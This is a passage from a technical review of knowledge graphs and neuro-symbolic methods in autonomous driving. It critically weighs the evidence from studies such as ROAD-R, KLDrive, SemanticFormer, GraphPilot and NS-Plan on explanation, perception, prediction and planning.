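One possible remedy is to train a network on the reasons that actually caused a decision. People or other models usually write the training explanations after the decision is made. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its explanations from three conventional planners. One planner keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead, another adds rules for changing lanes, and the third generates several paths, discards the unsafe ones and scores the rest. None of them uses a knowledge graph, but each works through explicit steps that software can record.

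The researchers ran the planners in simulation on 520 scenarios and logged the active constraints, the options considered and the final choice. They turned each log into a short text covering the scene, constraint, candidates and decision, and trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write the text and then the path. With three cameras, the average displacement error over three seconds fell from 0.47 without reasoning to 0.26 with detailed reasoning. With eight cameras, it fell from 0.54 to 0.26. A shorter text, which recorded what the planner decided but not how it had rejected the alternatives, gave errors of 0.28 with three cameras and 0.27 with eight, so most of the gain came from the main constraint and decision.

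These errors are distances from the planner's path, so the experiment shows that a network copies a planner better when it also learns the planner's intermediate steps. It doesn't show that the network drives better than the planner or would drive well on a real road. When the researchers trained on the lane-changing planner alone, the three-camera error rose to 3.60 because that planner handles junctions and turns badly.

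Gao and colleagues say the link between reasoning and motion holds "by construction". That is true of the planner, but the trained network doesn't run the planner. It generates new text and a new path, and can use the images for both. AutoVLA also writes its reasoning before its path, yet the path depends little on the content of that reasoning. To test faithfulness, the researchers would have to change "vehicle ahead, brake" to "road clear, keep speed" in the model's text and see whether the path speeds up. None of the main experiments does this. For now, the safest reading is that the reasoning is functional but its faithfulness is untested.

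### What a derivation trace explains

The steps by which a reasoner reaches a conclusion also explain it, so no explanation has to be constructed afterwards. For the stopped school bus, the reasoner derived the duty to stop from eight stored triples and two rules. This explains the reasoner's conclusion exactly, and anyone can check it by experiment. If an investigator deletes any one of the eight triples, such as the one about the flashing lights, and runs the reasoner again, it no longer derives the duty to stop.

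A conclusion can also have more than one sufficient reason. Let K be everything the reasoner works from and α the conclusion. A justification for α is a subset J of K such that α follows from J but not from any smaller part of J. Suppose engineers add a second rule that a car must stop for a school bus with its stop arm out. A bus showing both signals then gives two justifications for stopping. A reasoner can list both justifications, whereas the heat map in the earlier example was blank over both signals.

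The graph can also help when the car fails to stop. In that case there is no trace, but a program can compare the rule with the stored facts and report that six of the seven conditions held and that the graph contained nothing about flashing lights. An investigator would then know to check the camera recording. It is hard to get such a specific answer from a network's weights.

The trace, however, explains why the car stopped only if the reasoner's conclusion caused the stop. Suppose the emergency brake had already stopped the car for a child in front of the bus. The reasoner would still derive the duty to stop, and every line of the trace would be correct, but the trace would give the wrong cause. The safety driver made a similar mistake about the cyclist in the Motional tests.

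How the graph is connected to the car therefore matters more than how readable it is. A trace from a graph that only advises or vetoes doesn't show why a neural planner proposed the plan that the car followed. Engineers could use the trace as a full explanation of the stop only if the planner acted on the derived duty and a log showed that no other component intervened. CW-Net's explanations are faithful for a similar reason, since its last layer has to use the concepts. The graph adds a written rule in place of that layer's learned numbers.

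The experiment that Manalu and colleagues ran on sentences would also work on a graph. Researchers could delete the triple about the lights, keep the camera images the same, and see whether the car drives on. If it did, that would show the car relied on the triple, but such a car would also act on any false triple. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a car with a knowledge graph, so claims that graphs explain driving decisions rest on how the systems are designed, not on measurements.

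The trace also can't explain perception. The triples about the bus and its lights come from a camera network, and the trace ends there. If the "bus" was a yellow removal van, the trace clearly shows the error but not why the network made it, so the engineer has to go back to heat maps, concepts or the training data. This is a large gap, because people want explanations for events such as a stop for a vehicle that isn't there, as in the Motional test with the cone.

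A reasoner can also produce too many true conclusions to be helpful. The one that Westhofen and colleagues ran on recordings of junctions found hundreds of phenomena per moment, each with its own derivation. An investigator with enough time can search them, but a passenger needs another program to select the phenomenon that matters, and that program could select a plausible one that had no effect on the car.

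### Do explanations help the people who get them?

The CW-Net team tested explanations on people. On the track, the concept display helped safety drivers predict what the car would do in surprising situations. In larger online studies, people without special training watched real driving situations from Las Vegas, and the explanations also significantly improved their predictions.

The cyclist case suggests how this might help safety drivers take over. After the display showed that the planner was ignoring the cyclist, the safety driver became more cautious around cyclists, and follow-up analysis showed that the caution was justified. But the main result concerns predicting the car's behaviour, which is easier than taking control in time. The evidence on fault-finding consists of individual cases, such as the cone, where the display helped the researchers identify and eventually fix a problem.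 It doesn't show how much faster engineers find faults with the display than with their usual tools.

In the cyclist case, a good explanation rightly reduced the driver's trust in the planner. More trust is an improvement only if the car is reliable enough to justify it, but NVIDIA assumes it is always an improvement when it promises that explanations build trust. A fluent explanation that had little influence on the car's path could persuade a safety driver to relax at the wrong moment.

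No user study appears to have tested whether explanations drawn from a knowledge graph affect trust, help drivers take over or help engineers find faults. The last would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could plant faults in a driving system, some in the rules and some in the perception, and give half the engineers derivation traces and the other half the usual recordings and logs. The traces should save a lot of time when a rule is wrong. When the perception is wrong, they should at least lead the engineer to the false triple, but finding out why the network produced it would probably take as long as it does with recordings and logs.

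## Does background knowledge improve what the car perceives?

A knowledge graph depends on the facts that perception puts into it, so researchers have tried to improve those facts with background knowledge. For example, drivers expect a child to follow a ball that rolls into the road, and they know that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. Researchers have used this kind of knowledge to predict objects that a detector missed, to train networks that recognise road signs, and to correct outputs that can't be true. Much of the work dates from before 2025, and some of the networks it improved were weak even by the standards of the time.

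### Guessing what the camera missed

*Knowledge-infused Learning for Entity Prediction in Driving Scenes* (Wickramarachchi, Henson and Sheth, 2021) treats a missed object as a missing link in a graph. The researchers converted two public collections of annotated drives into graphs, using an OWL ontology with 38 classes of object and event. PandaSet has 103 eight-second drives from the San Francisco area, and NuScenes has 1,000 twenty-second drives from Boston and Singapore. A frame with a car in it gives triples such as (frame 57, includes, car 12) and (car 12, type, Car). The researchers added a shortcut, (frame 57, includesType, Car), because the embedding methods they used predict single links, not chains of two. They then hid some of these shortcuts and tried to recover them from the rest of the graph.

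TransE, the simplest of the three methods they tried, gives a triple the score

f(h, r, t) = −|h + r − t|

where h, r and t are vectors of 100 numbers for the frame, the relation and the class. A triple is plausible if adding the relation's vector to the frame's vector gives a point close to the class's vector. This works badly for a frame that contains a car, a pedestrian and a bus, because h + r is a single point and can't be close to all three classes unless their vectors are nearly the same. Another method, HolE, multiplies the entries of h and t instead of adding vectors, so one frame can score highly with several very different classes.

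Each method got as many guesses as a frame had hidden classes, and its accuracy was the share of those classes it guessed correctly. On PandaSet, HolE reached 88.9%, compared with 23.0% for TransE and 27.2% for a simple program that counts which objects appear together. On NuScenes, HolE reached only 13.8%, and the best method, ConvKB, reached 36.4%.

The 88.9% probably overstates what the method could do in a car. The researchers hid the shortcuts, but they don't describe removing the longer route from the same frame to the same class. If the training data still contained (frame 57, includes, car 12) and (car 12, type, Car), those two triples together already gave the answer. In a car, there would be no such triples for a child the detector missed. When the researchers built a graph with only the shortcuts, HolE's accuracy fell to 16.6%, and the best method reached 29.0%, barely more than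 the counting program. They concluded that information about individual objects is important, but leaked answers could also explain the drop.

The experiment also used people's annotations rather than a detector's output, so no object was missing because of glare or a parked van. Adding street names and other features from OpenStreetMap lowered HolE's accuracy to 74.5%, even though combining sources is one of the proposed benefits of graphs. The researchers suggest that accuracy fell because the map added 34% more classes to guess from but only 3% more triples to learn from.

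A follow-up paper, *Knowledge-based Entity Prediction for Improved Machine Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Wickramarachchi, Henson and Sheth, 2022), proposed writing the predicted objects back into the scene graph for the planner to use. A reasoner would then treat a predicted child the same as a detected one, unless the graph distinguished them. The prediction also covers the whole frame and gives no position, so a planner could slow down because a child may be nearby, but it couldn't steer around one.

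### Training a network with a graph of road signs

One of the traffic-sign networks in the verification contest made about five times as many errors on Chinese signs as on the German ones it had learned from. Monka and colleagues tried to reduce this kind of drop in accuracy in *Learning Visual Models using a Knowledge Graph as a Trainer* (2021). They built a small graph of the 43 German and 58 Chinese signs in two datasets, using published road-sign standards and none of the images. They then represented each sign in the graph as a vector of 300 numbers and trained a network to give each image a vector close to that of the sign it showed.

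An ordinary classifier learns each sign as a separate category, with no information about which signs are alike. The graph supplies that information, because signs that share properties tend to get similar vectors. According to *A Survey on Visual Transfer Learning using Knowledge Graphs* (2022), a network trained with the graph did better in transfer tasks than the same network trained without it, so the graph seems to have helped.

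This doesn't show that a carmaker needs the graph today. The German dataset has only about 52,000 images and the Chinese one about 6,000. In the study of pedestrian detectors that Wörmann and colleagues describe, larger and more varied data improved transfer without any graph. The graph should help most with signs too rare to photograph often, because a published standard describes them as fully as the common ones.

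A similar graph can help the people who label the images. *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (2020) describes an annotation tool that narrowed the options for each sign from 845 to about nine. This is a modest use, but a person makes the final choice and the car does not need the graph.

### Labels that can't all be true

An ordinary detector can report a traffic light as both red and green, because it scores each label separately. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) measured how often detectors produce such impossible results, using 22 videos of about eight minutes each, filmed from a car in Oxford. Annotators had used 41 labels to mark what each road user or traffic light was, what it was doing and where it was. *ROAD-R* added 243 requirements written in propositional logic, which combines statements using "and",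 "or" and "not". Most forbid two labels from applying to the same object, and a few set other conditions, such as that anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The list leaves out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians sometimes cross elsewhere.

Six detectors, all state of the art at the time, broke at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions. Eleonora Giunchiglia told Computer Vision News (2022) that she had expected 15 to 20% and reran the experiment several times because she couldn't believe the result, which she remembered as 89%.

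The figure is less alarming than it sounds. The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, and fewer than five million of them satisfy all the requirements, so a detector that scores labels separately can easily produce a forbidden combination. Leaving out labels can also break two of the requirements: there must be at least one agent, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. A detector that isn't confident enough to give any label breaks both. The share of predictions with a violation rose to 99% at the strictest confidence threshold, and most predictions broke about two requirements, so many violations were probably missing labels. However, all six detectors also made contradictory predictions, reporting some traffic lights as red and green at once.

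The researchers first tried adding a penalty during training. If a detector scores a light 0.9 for red and 0.8 for green, one version of the penalty is proportional to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and it falls to zero when either score does. The best version of the penalty raised accuracy a little in nearly every case, but it didn't significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a requirement.

They also tried correcting the output with a solver, which took about a millisecond to search for a nearby set of labels that satisfied all 243 requirements. Changing as few labels as possible made every detector less accurate. For a light labelled both red and green, dropping either label counts as one change, so this method could remove the correct one. When the solver instead prioritised changing labels that the detector often gets wrong, accuracy never fell. With both the penalty and the correction,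 the best detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects missed and false detections, rose from 30.78 to 31.81.

The corrected output always satisfies the requirements. But a red light labelled "green" satisfies them too.

Later work put the correction inside the network, so that training could take it into account. *CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues) describes a framework that makes any network comply with given requirements by design. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package of such methods and reports that the score on the Oxford videos rose from 28.8 to 30.3.

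### Is the logic worth the trouble?

Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024), in *ROAD-Waymo*, repeated the exercise on a much larger set of American videos, with 251 requirements. On the test set, the penalty that worked best raised the score for recognising locations from 15.72 to 16.89 and for recognising agents from 19.61 to 19.96, but lowered the score for recognising actions from 16.00 to 15.66. It also made training about 2.75 times slower. Constraints can also take up a lot of memory. Manas and colleagues mention one framework that needed more than 100 GiB for its constraints until its designers found a representation that took less than 25 GiB.

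On the same videos, YOLOv8, an ordinary detector, scored 31.6 for agents without the logical requirements. It doesn't recognise actions or locations, so it can't completely replace the other network. But changing the detector raised the agent score by about twelve points, while adding the requirements raised it by about a third of a point.

The requirements were much more useful for checking the training data. Khan and colleagues ran them over the human annotations, sent every violation back to the annotators, and repeated this four times until no violations were left. The annotators corrected 6,276 of about 54,000 road-user tracks. One requirement was that nothing can move towards and away from the car at the same time. The earlier Oxford project had dropped that requirement because some of its annotations violated it, and so kept the faulty labels.

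Logic may also help when labels are scarce. The *2022 Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop Poster* (2022) reports preliminary results for a method that lets a network label some of the Oxford video itself and uses logic to make those labels more reliable. The score rose from 15.12 to 21.98 when humans had labelled 10% of the data, but only from 27.08 to 27.88 when they had labelled half. The poster gives a single baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the logic and how much from the extra video. Either way, the benefit nearly disappeared with more labelled data, and companies with large fleets have a great deal of data.

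Somebody also has to write the requirements. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, used language models to write them and built the results into a network's final layer, which sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.30 to red alone, 0.25 to green alone, 0.35 to both and 0.10 to neither. If exactly one colour is allowed, red rises to 0.30/0.55, or about 0.55, and green to 0.45. The layer has removed the forbidden combinations, but red and green are still almost equally likely.

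For most of the 18 tasks, the strongest language model wrote requirements exactly equivalent to the experts'. The Oxford videos were an exception. The network's F1 score was 0.22 with the model's requirements and 0.31 with the experts', and two smaller language models produced nothing usable. The model's requirements may not entirely explain the drop, because on some other tasks the score fell by 0.08 or 0.09 even though the requirements were equivalent. All the language models were open-weight and had at most 117 billion parameters, so stronger models would probably do better.

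### Finding errors in the map

Engineers can check a map for contradictions in much the same way as they check a set of labels. Qiu, Ayara and Glimm proposed using an ontology for this in *Ontology-based map data quality assurance* (2021). *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (2026) cites their work and presents a newer checking method. The term "Reference-Free" in its title suggests that such checks need no second map for comparison.

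Suppose the constraints are that no lane is both one-way eastbound and one-way westbound, and that every lane entering a junction connects to a lane leaving it. An OWL reasoner would report a lane marked with both directions but not a missing connection, because under the open-world assumption the connection may exist without being in the map. The checker has to treat the map as complete to find that error.

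These checks are more dependable than most uses of a graph in perception because they run before the car drives and don't rely on its cameras. But they find only errors that break a constraint. If roadworks moved the lanes last week, the old map is wrong but may still satisfy every constraint.

### KLDrive: answering questions from a scene graph

*KLDrive* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative recent test. Its system answers questions about recorded traffic scenes, such as "How many cars are in front of the standing pedestrian?", but doesn't plan a path. It builds a graph of the objects in the scene, which a language model with 7 billion parameters then queries. The graph has a fixed list of object types, motion states and directions, but no formal ontology or reasoner, so it is closer to a scene graph than to a full knowledge graph.

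Three detectors supply the objects: one uses cameras, one uses lidar and one combines them. The system merges detections that agree, and fills short gaps by interpolating between an object's positions before and after. It then decides which candidates to keep by minimising an "energy":

E = Σᵢ zᵢ(Kᵢ + Aᵢ + Sᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ zᵢzⱼPᵢⱼ

zᵢ is 1 if the system keeps candidate i and 0 if it doesn't. K is low for candidates that the detectors report confidently, and A is high when an object's stated motion doesn't fit its speed. S is high when neighbouring frames or nearby detections give little support, and P is high for two candidates that look like the same object. Suppose two detections of one van have energies of −0.8 and −0.6, and a duplicate penalty of 0.9 applies if both are kept. Keeping both gives a total of −0.5, while keeping only the first gives −0.8. The system chooses the lower total, so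 it drops the second detection.

To answer the question about the pedestrian, the language model calls one operation to find standing pedestrians, another to select the cars in front of them, and a third to count those cars. Ordinary code carries out each operation, so an engineer can follow how the system reached its answer.

The researchers tested the system on questions from NuScenes-QA, a benchmark based on the NuScenes drives. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. MAPLM, the best competing system, is a language model that the researchers fine-tuned on driving questions. Qwen3Vision-8B is a general vision-language model given only a few examples. For the last column, the researchers built the graph from the dataset's annotations instead of the detectors' output.

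| Question | Qwen3Vision-8B | MAPLM | KLDrive | KLDrive with correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does such an object exist? | 64.16 | 79.29 | 74.67 | 88.55 |
| How many are there? | 10.30 | 18.45 | 64.46 | 78.92 |
| What kind of object is it? | 27.66 | 60.67 | 54.30 | 80.11 |
| What is its status? | 26.11 | 58.38 | 57.84 | 85.72 |
| Do two objects have the same status? | 39.63 | 70.55 | 53.23 | 82.01 |
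| All questions | 39.53 | 60.17 | 65.04 | 84.49 |

KLDrive's overall lead of about five points comes entirely from counting questions, and MAPLM is ahead on every other type. Ordinary code counts perfectly once it has the right list. The language model answered only 21% of the counting questions correctly when it had the correct facts but no operations to call, so the improvement came from letting a program do the counting.

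On a second benchmark, GVQA, which asks for answers in sentences, KLDrive scores 42.45 on a measure called SPICE. Tian and colleagues claim this is the best result, but their own table lists 43.75 for LLaVA, a general vision-language model. Another rival, DriveLM, is slightly ahead of KLDrive on the other two measures.

The last column of the table matters most to the case for knowledge graphs. KLDrive gets about 35% of questions wrong with its own detectors and between 15% and 16% wrong with correct facts, so perception accounts for more than half of the errors. Correct facts help most with comparing objects (29 percentage points), reporting their status (28 points) and identifying them (26 points). KLDrive makes more errors on trucks and buses, which look alike, than on traffic cones, where almost every answer is right.

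Better detection would therefore help this system more than better reasoning, and its designers worked hard on detection. The camera detector alone found 41% of the annotated objects, the lidar detector 40%, and the combined detector 77%. Together, the three found 88%. But a graph built from the merged detections without cleaning had an overall accuracy of only 28%. The cleaning step raised this to 65%. It relies mostly on agreement between sensors and between frames, and apart from the check on motion, it uses little background knowledge.

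When the facts are correct, the remaining errors come mainly from questions that involve several objects. Accuracy on counting questions was 85% when the question referred to one group of objects, but 54% when it also involved a relation to another object. The operations are deterministic, so the likely causes are that the language model calls the wrong ones or that the question is ambiguous. For example, if several pedestrians are standing nearby, the system takes the nearest, who may not be the one the question refers to.

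The general vision-language models in the comparison had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their results show that small models answer such questions poorly without help, but not how well the strongest models of late 2026 would answer them. Those models might close much of the gap in counting, especially if they could write and run code.

Tian and colleagues designed KLDrive for analysing recordings, not for use while driving. It took 1.26 seconds per question on a workstation graphics card and 57 seconds on a computer small enough to fit in a vehicle. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 800 metres in 57 seconds. Faster hardware would shorten the wait, but the step that fills gaps in an object's track still wouldn't work while driving, because it can't place a hidden cyclist until the cyclist reappears.

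## Do explicit relations and rules improve prediction and planning?

Knowledge graphs can also support prediction and planning. Researchers tried this early on at junctions, where a few right-of-way rules settle most conflicts. Regele, Zhao and Buechel each led projects in which an ontology described the traffic scene and helped the car decide what to do. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (Manas and Paschke, 2025) reviews several such systems. One combined an OWL description of the road with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that can infer a driver's intended manoeuvre from a sequence of observed movements. The added knowledge let it predict manoeuvres further ahead. Manas and Paschke find that rule-based ontologies work well in structured places such as intersections but struggle with unfamiliar scenarios, and that writing them by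 hand limits how far they can be extended.

Most newer systems leave the final path to a neural network and supply it with relations or rules. They are less clear than the older systems, but the graph's benefit is easier to measure because researchers can run the same network with and without it.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the program plans a path for a recorded scene, and researchers compare it with the path the human driver took. The car never follows the plan, and the other road users keep to their recorded paths whatever the program plans. Suppose the human passed a parked van at 5 m/s, but the program would have waited behind it. After three seconds the program's error is 15 metres, although waiting may have been safe. The error figures for Neuro-Symbolic Drive, which learned from the logged reasons of rule-based planners, came from open-loop tests.

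In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan, and the planner then makes a new one from the car's new position. Small errors can build up until the car leaves its lane or blocks a junction. Closed-loop results are therefore much better evidence about driving, although simulated streets are simpler than real ones.

### Predicting where other vehicles will go

*nuScenes Knowledge Graph*, by Mlodzian, Sun and colleagues, converts the nuScenes recordings into a graph for predicting traffic. Most of the team worked at Bosch, and it included Luettin, the lead author of the 2022 survey. The graph has a formal OWL ontology. Each road user has one node for lasting properties such as size, and another for each recorded moment, with its position and speed. Other relations show whether one road user is following another, whether two are travelling side by side, and whether their paths may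 cross.

The ontology divides lanes into snippets of at most 20 metres, each with a single type of border on either side. The relation between neighbouring snippets identifies the line a car would have to cross, for example switchViaSingleSolid. Mlodzian and colleagues sensibly kept the illegal crossings in the graph because drivers sometimes make them. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* that traffic rules help a predictor by reducing the number of possible futures, but that people often speed, cross solid lines and ignore stop signs. A predictor can therefore use a solid line only as evidence of what another driver will probably do, whereas a planner can treat it as a limit on its own path.

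Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SemanticFormer*, built a predictor on this graph. It uses "meta-paths", which are patterns of node types and relations such as

vehicle → isOn → lane snippet → switchVia → lane snippet → switchVia → lane snippet.

This pattern finds the places a vehicle could reach by changing lanes twice. For each pattern, a neural network combines the numbers stored at the matching nodes. The network learns how much weight to give each node and each pattern, then produces 25 candidate paths. A final step compares these paths with permitted routes through the road network and the typical speeds on those routes, and keeps five.

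The predictor uses two seconds of motion to forecast the next six. Counting only the best of its five guesses, its average error was 1.18 metres, compared with 1.19 for LAformer, a strong predictor without the knowledge graph, and 1.18 for two others. The share of its forecasts that ended more than two metres from the true position was 50%, against 48% for LAformer. With ten guesses, the gap widened to 43% against 33%. When an earlier version of the predictor was limited to a single guess, its error was nearly three metres on ordinary lanes.

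Sun and colleagues also ran what they call an unfair comparison, in which the program kept the five candidates whose speeds best matched the vehicle's actual future speed. The error fell to 0.86 metres. Much of the predictor's error therefore comes from getting drivers' speeds wrong, and a relation between two lane snippets provides little information about speed.

The revised paper, *SemanticFormer* (2024), includes a fairer test of the graph itself. Its abstract reports that replacing the original graphs of two existing predictors, VectorNet and LAformer, with the knowledge graph improved their performance by 5% and 4% respectively. LAformer's error was 1.19 metres, so 4% is about five centimetres. This is decent evidence that the graph helps, because the predictors' basic designs stayed the same. But the new graph also contained more information, such as stop areas and types of lane border,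 so it's unclear whether the gains came from named relations or just from the extra facts about the road.

One result in the first version of the paper suggests that the detailed vocabulary mattered little. When the researchers merged the many kinds of lane border into two relations, for permitted and forbidden lane changes, the error stayed at 1.24 metres. It fell to 1.19 metres only after further changes, including using a different type of graph network and adding meta-paths, so it is unclear which change was responsible. The experiments support giving a predictor explicit relations, but they don't test reasoning with traffic rules, which the researchers left for future work.

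### Training a planner with scene graphs

*GraphPilot* (Schmidt, Enzweiler and Valada, 2025) tested relations in closed loop. It added a written scene graph to the prompts of planners built on language models, with statements such as "car_0 in direct front of, left of, near to ego", where "ego" is the automated car. It used no formal ontology or reasoner. For training, a program generated the graphs from the simulator's record of every object, so they had no detection errors.

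The graphs came in three sizes. The full graph contained road users, roads, lanes, junctions, traffic lights and signs. A road-level graph left out the lanes, and an actor-only graph kept the road users and the relations between them. The researchers wrote each graph as plain text, JSON or YAML, and tried several prompt layouts.

Their main method uses the graph only during training, and the finished planner receives its usual camera images and instructions. The table shows driving scores out of 100, which combine the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other offences. The six graph versions all use actor-only graphs but differ in format and prompt layout. LMDrive and BEVDriver were tested on one benchmark and SimLingo on another, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

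| Planner | Original | Trained further without graphs | Trained with graphs, average of six versions | Trained with graphs, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 42.9 | 41.5 | 47.4 | 51.8 |
| BEVDriver | 44.7 | 48.9 | 49.5 | 56.1 |
| SimLingo | 87.4 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 88.9 |

The second column of scores is a control for extra training, which might improve any planner. All six versions of LMDrive beat this control. Only three versions of BEVDriver did, and its average gain was 0.6 points, so its score of 56.1 depends heavily on picking the best of six. The researchers tested each trained version three times but trained it only once, so their error margins (mostly one to three points for LMDrive and BEVDriver) don't include variation between training runs.

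Schmidt and colleagues also measured the effect of the relations separately from that of the other prompt changes, which few studies in this area do. LMDrive scored 44.1 with the new prompt layout and an empty graph, 46.0 when the graph listed road users without relations, and 51.8 when it included the relations. The relations accounted for more than half of the gain over further training without graphs. This is the clearest evidence for explicit relations in planning, though it covers only one planner and one graph format.

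The same experiments are evidence against the idea that more knowledge is better. The road-level graph scored 46.2 and the full graph 43.6, slightly below the empty one. The full graph contains the lanes and the traffic lights that control them, which a right-of-way rule would need. But its text is also about six times as long as the actor-only graph's, and LMDrive may simply have handled the longer input poorly.

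Leaving traffic lights out of the graphs may have led to more red-light offences. LMDrive's rate of these offences was 0.10 after further training without graphs but 2.07 after training with actor-only graphs, close to the original model's 2.31. The planner trained without graphs completed less of each route (48% against 56%) and so had fewer chances to run a light, but that can't account for a twentyfold difference. A planner can evidently achieve a better driving score and still have a serious fault that an explicit rule would catch.

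In another experiment, LMDrive received graphs during both training and driving, and the researchers corrupted the graphs used while driving by deleting nodes and relations and changing labels. At the heaviest level of corruption, with up to 60% deleted, the planner scored 47.3, compared with 46.9 with intact graphs. Schmidt and colleagues interpret this as robustness. It could equally mean that the planner made little use of the graph while driving, since it drove about as well without one. In that case, the graph would be useful for training but not for checking or explaining a decision.

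The gains were less clear on real recordings. SpaceDrive, another planner based on a language model, was trained with graphs on the nuScenes dataset. Its plans then entered areas closed to traffic less often than after further training without graphs (1.19% against 1.45%), but they resulted in collisions slightly more often (0.23% against 0.20%).

### A rule about a hidden pedestrian

The system by Liu and colleagues in which a reasoner advises a neural planner is much closer to the full proposal. Its driving-risk knowledge graph has an OWL ontology and 177 rules, 39 of which infer a risk that one road user poses to another. These 39 rules cover 27 types of risk and average about ten conditions each.

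One of the rules, R5-2-2-9, deals with a vehicle that brakes for no visible reason. In the example that Liu and colleagues give, a vehicle ahead and to the right brakes suddenly because a pedestrian is crossing in front of it. The automated car's camera can't see the pedestrian. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The system recognises from the tracked motion that the vehicle is braking.
2. It looks for a visible cause among the facts and finds none.
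3. It classifies the braking as an unexpected event.
4. Rule R5-2-2-9 applies, and the reasoner derives that an unseen object may be crossing in front of the vehicle.
5. A further step derives that this is a risk to the automated car.

The vision-language model chose to brake hard and stay in its lane when it received the event, the risk and a plain description of the rule. When it instead received rules that matched keywords from the scene, including one about a pedestrian lying in the road, it chose to slow down gently.

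Step 2 is harder than it looks because the rules can contain only positive conditions, and under the open-world assumption a cause that isn't recorded is unknown rather than absent. So some part of the system has to record "no visible cause" as a fact, and the paper doesn't explain how. The rule does tend to fail in a safe direction. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian in plain view, the rule may still apply and the car will still brake. If the tracker misses the braking, the rule does nothing.

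The researchers compared several kinds of advice with the same planner on 387 test scenes. The collision score mainly reflects whether the car causes a crash. The planning score is the collision score multiplied by a score for staying on the road and by a combined score for progress, comfort and resemblance to human driving.

| Advice in the prompt | Collision score | Planning score | Average distance from the recorded path |
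|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.22 | 61.55 | 1.700 m |
| 16 rules found by keyword | 87.53 | 62.88 | 1.644 m |
| Descriptions of the rules that applied | 89.11 | 62.68 | 1.718 m |
| Derived events and risks | 89.24 | 63.22 | 1.707 m |
| Derived events and risks, with descriptions | 90.29 | 64.18 | 1.728 m |

The paper's headline gains of 1.30 and 2.76 points compare the last row with the keyword row. Keyword search had already produced about half of the total improvement in the planning score. The plans also moved slightly further from what the human drivers did, which may not be bad if the humans took risks.

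The third row fits poorly with the paper's argument that a rule helps only if it applies to the scene. The model given descriptions of exactly the right rules had a slightly lower planning score but a higher collision score than the model given 16 rules chosen by keyword, most of which didn't apply. Specifying which object endangers which seems to matter more than giving the model the rule.

A difference of 2.76 points on 387 scenes is about 11 scenes. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the reasoner's advice prevented 11 collisions and caused none, but quite a plausible one if it prevented 31 and caused 20. The paper reports only the averages, with no repeated training runs, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

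Liu and colleagues also measured how well keyword search finds applicable rules. With 16 rules per scene, it found 66% of the risk rules that the reasoner had used, but only 8% of the rules it returned supported a risk in that scene. The reasoner scored 100% on both measures because, as the researchers state, its own output defined which rules were applicable. The measures therefore don't detect wrong rules or hazards that have no rule.

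The experiment also does not separate the effect of logic from the effect of extra information. The language model receives images from the front camera, while the reasoner uses the tracked positions and speeds of surrounding road users. The reasoner's conclusions may help mainly because they direct the model to an object the tracker had found. To test this, the researchers could give the model a list of the nearest and fastest-changing objects, with no rules, and see how much of the gain remains.

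### A logic program that steers the network

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) connects the logic more directly to the path. Its system, NS-Plan, uses a logic program, a close relative of a knowledge graph with rules. Perception supplies facts about each object, such as its type, distance, speed and time to collision. A language model reads these facts and writes three to six rules for the current frame, each with a suggested action and speed. The Clingo solver combines these rules with fixed safety rules. If suggestions conflict, emergencies take priority over precautions, and precautions over compliance and efficiency. The result is one of nine actions, such as "yield" or "nudge left", and one of six target speeds.

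The system converts this decision into learned numbers that influence the shape of the path and the speed at which it begins. A simple mathematical model of a car then calculates a path from the steering and acceleration that the network predicts. Finally, the network adds a correction:

final path = calculated path + λ tanh(correction)

The tanh function keeps its value between −1 and 1, so λ limits how far the correction can move each point.

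Wei and AbdAlmageed call the decisions "deterministic and formally verifiable". That is true of the solver, but not of the language model or the final path. The language model may write a bad rule, and although the system sends rules with errors or contradictions back for rewriting, a consistent rule can still be wrong about the road. When the solver decides on "emergency stop", nothing forces the final path to stop, because the decision reaches the network as numbers and the correction comes afterwards. The main results don't include how often the path carries out the decision, which would be easy to measure and a better test of the logic than any of the reported scores.

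In open-loop tests on nuScenes, NS-Plan's average distance from the human path was 0.49 metres, compared with 0.60 for MomAD, the end-to-end planner it builds on. The average collision rate fell from 0.09% to 0.07%, with a spread of 0.01 points over three training runs, but SparseDrive, an older planner, had already reached 0.08%. Over the first second, the collision rate rose from 0.01% to 0.03%. The test set has 6,019 samples, or about 12,000 half-second steps within the first second, so this is a rise from roughly one colliding step to four. Neither change in collision rate is large enough to support much of a conclusion.

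The researchers also tested the parts separately, with one training run for each version.

| Version | Average distance from the human path | Collisions in the first second | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MomAD | 0.60 m | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| With the car model only | 0.58 m | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| With the logic only | 0.49 m | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| With both | 0.48 m | 0.03% | 0.08% |

Adding the logic alone brought the path much closer to the human one but did not reduce collisions. Adding it to a version that already had the car model reduced the collision rate from 0.11% to 0.08%. The MomAD row repeats that planner's published figures, so some of the differences may come from extra training. No version passes the language model's suggestions straight to the network, so the gain in accuracy could come from the language model's general knowledge of driving, and the solver may have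 contributed little.

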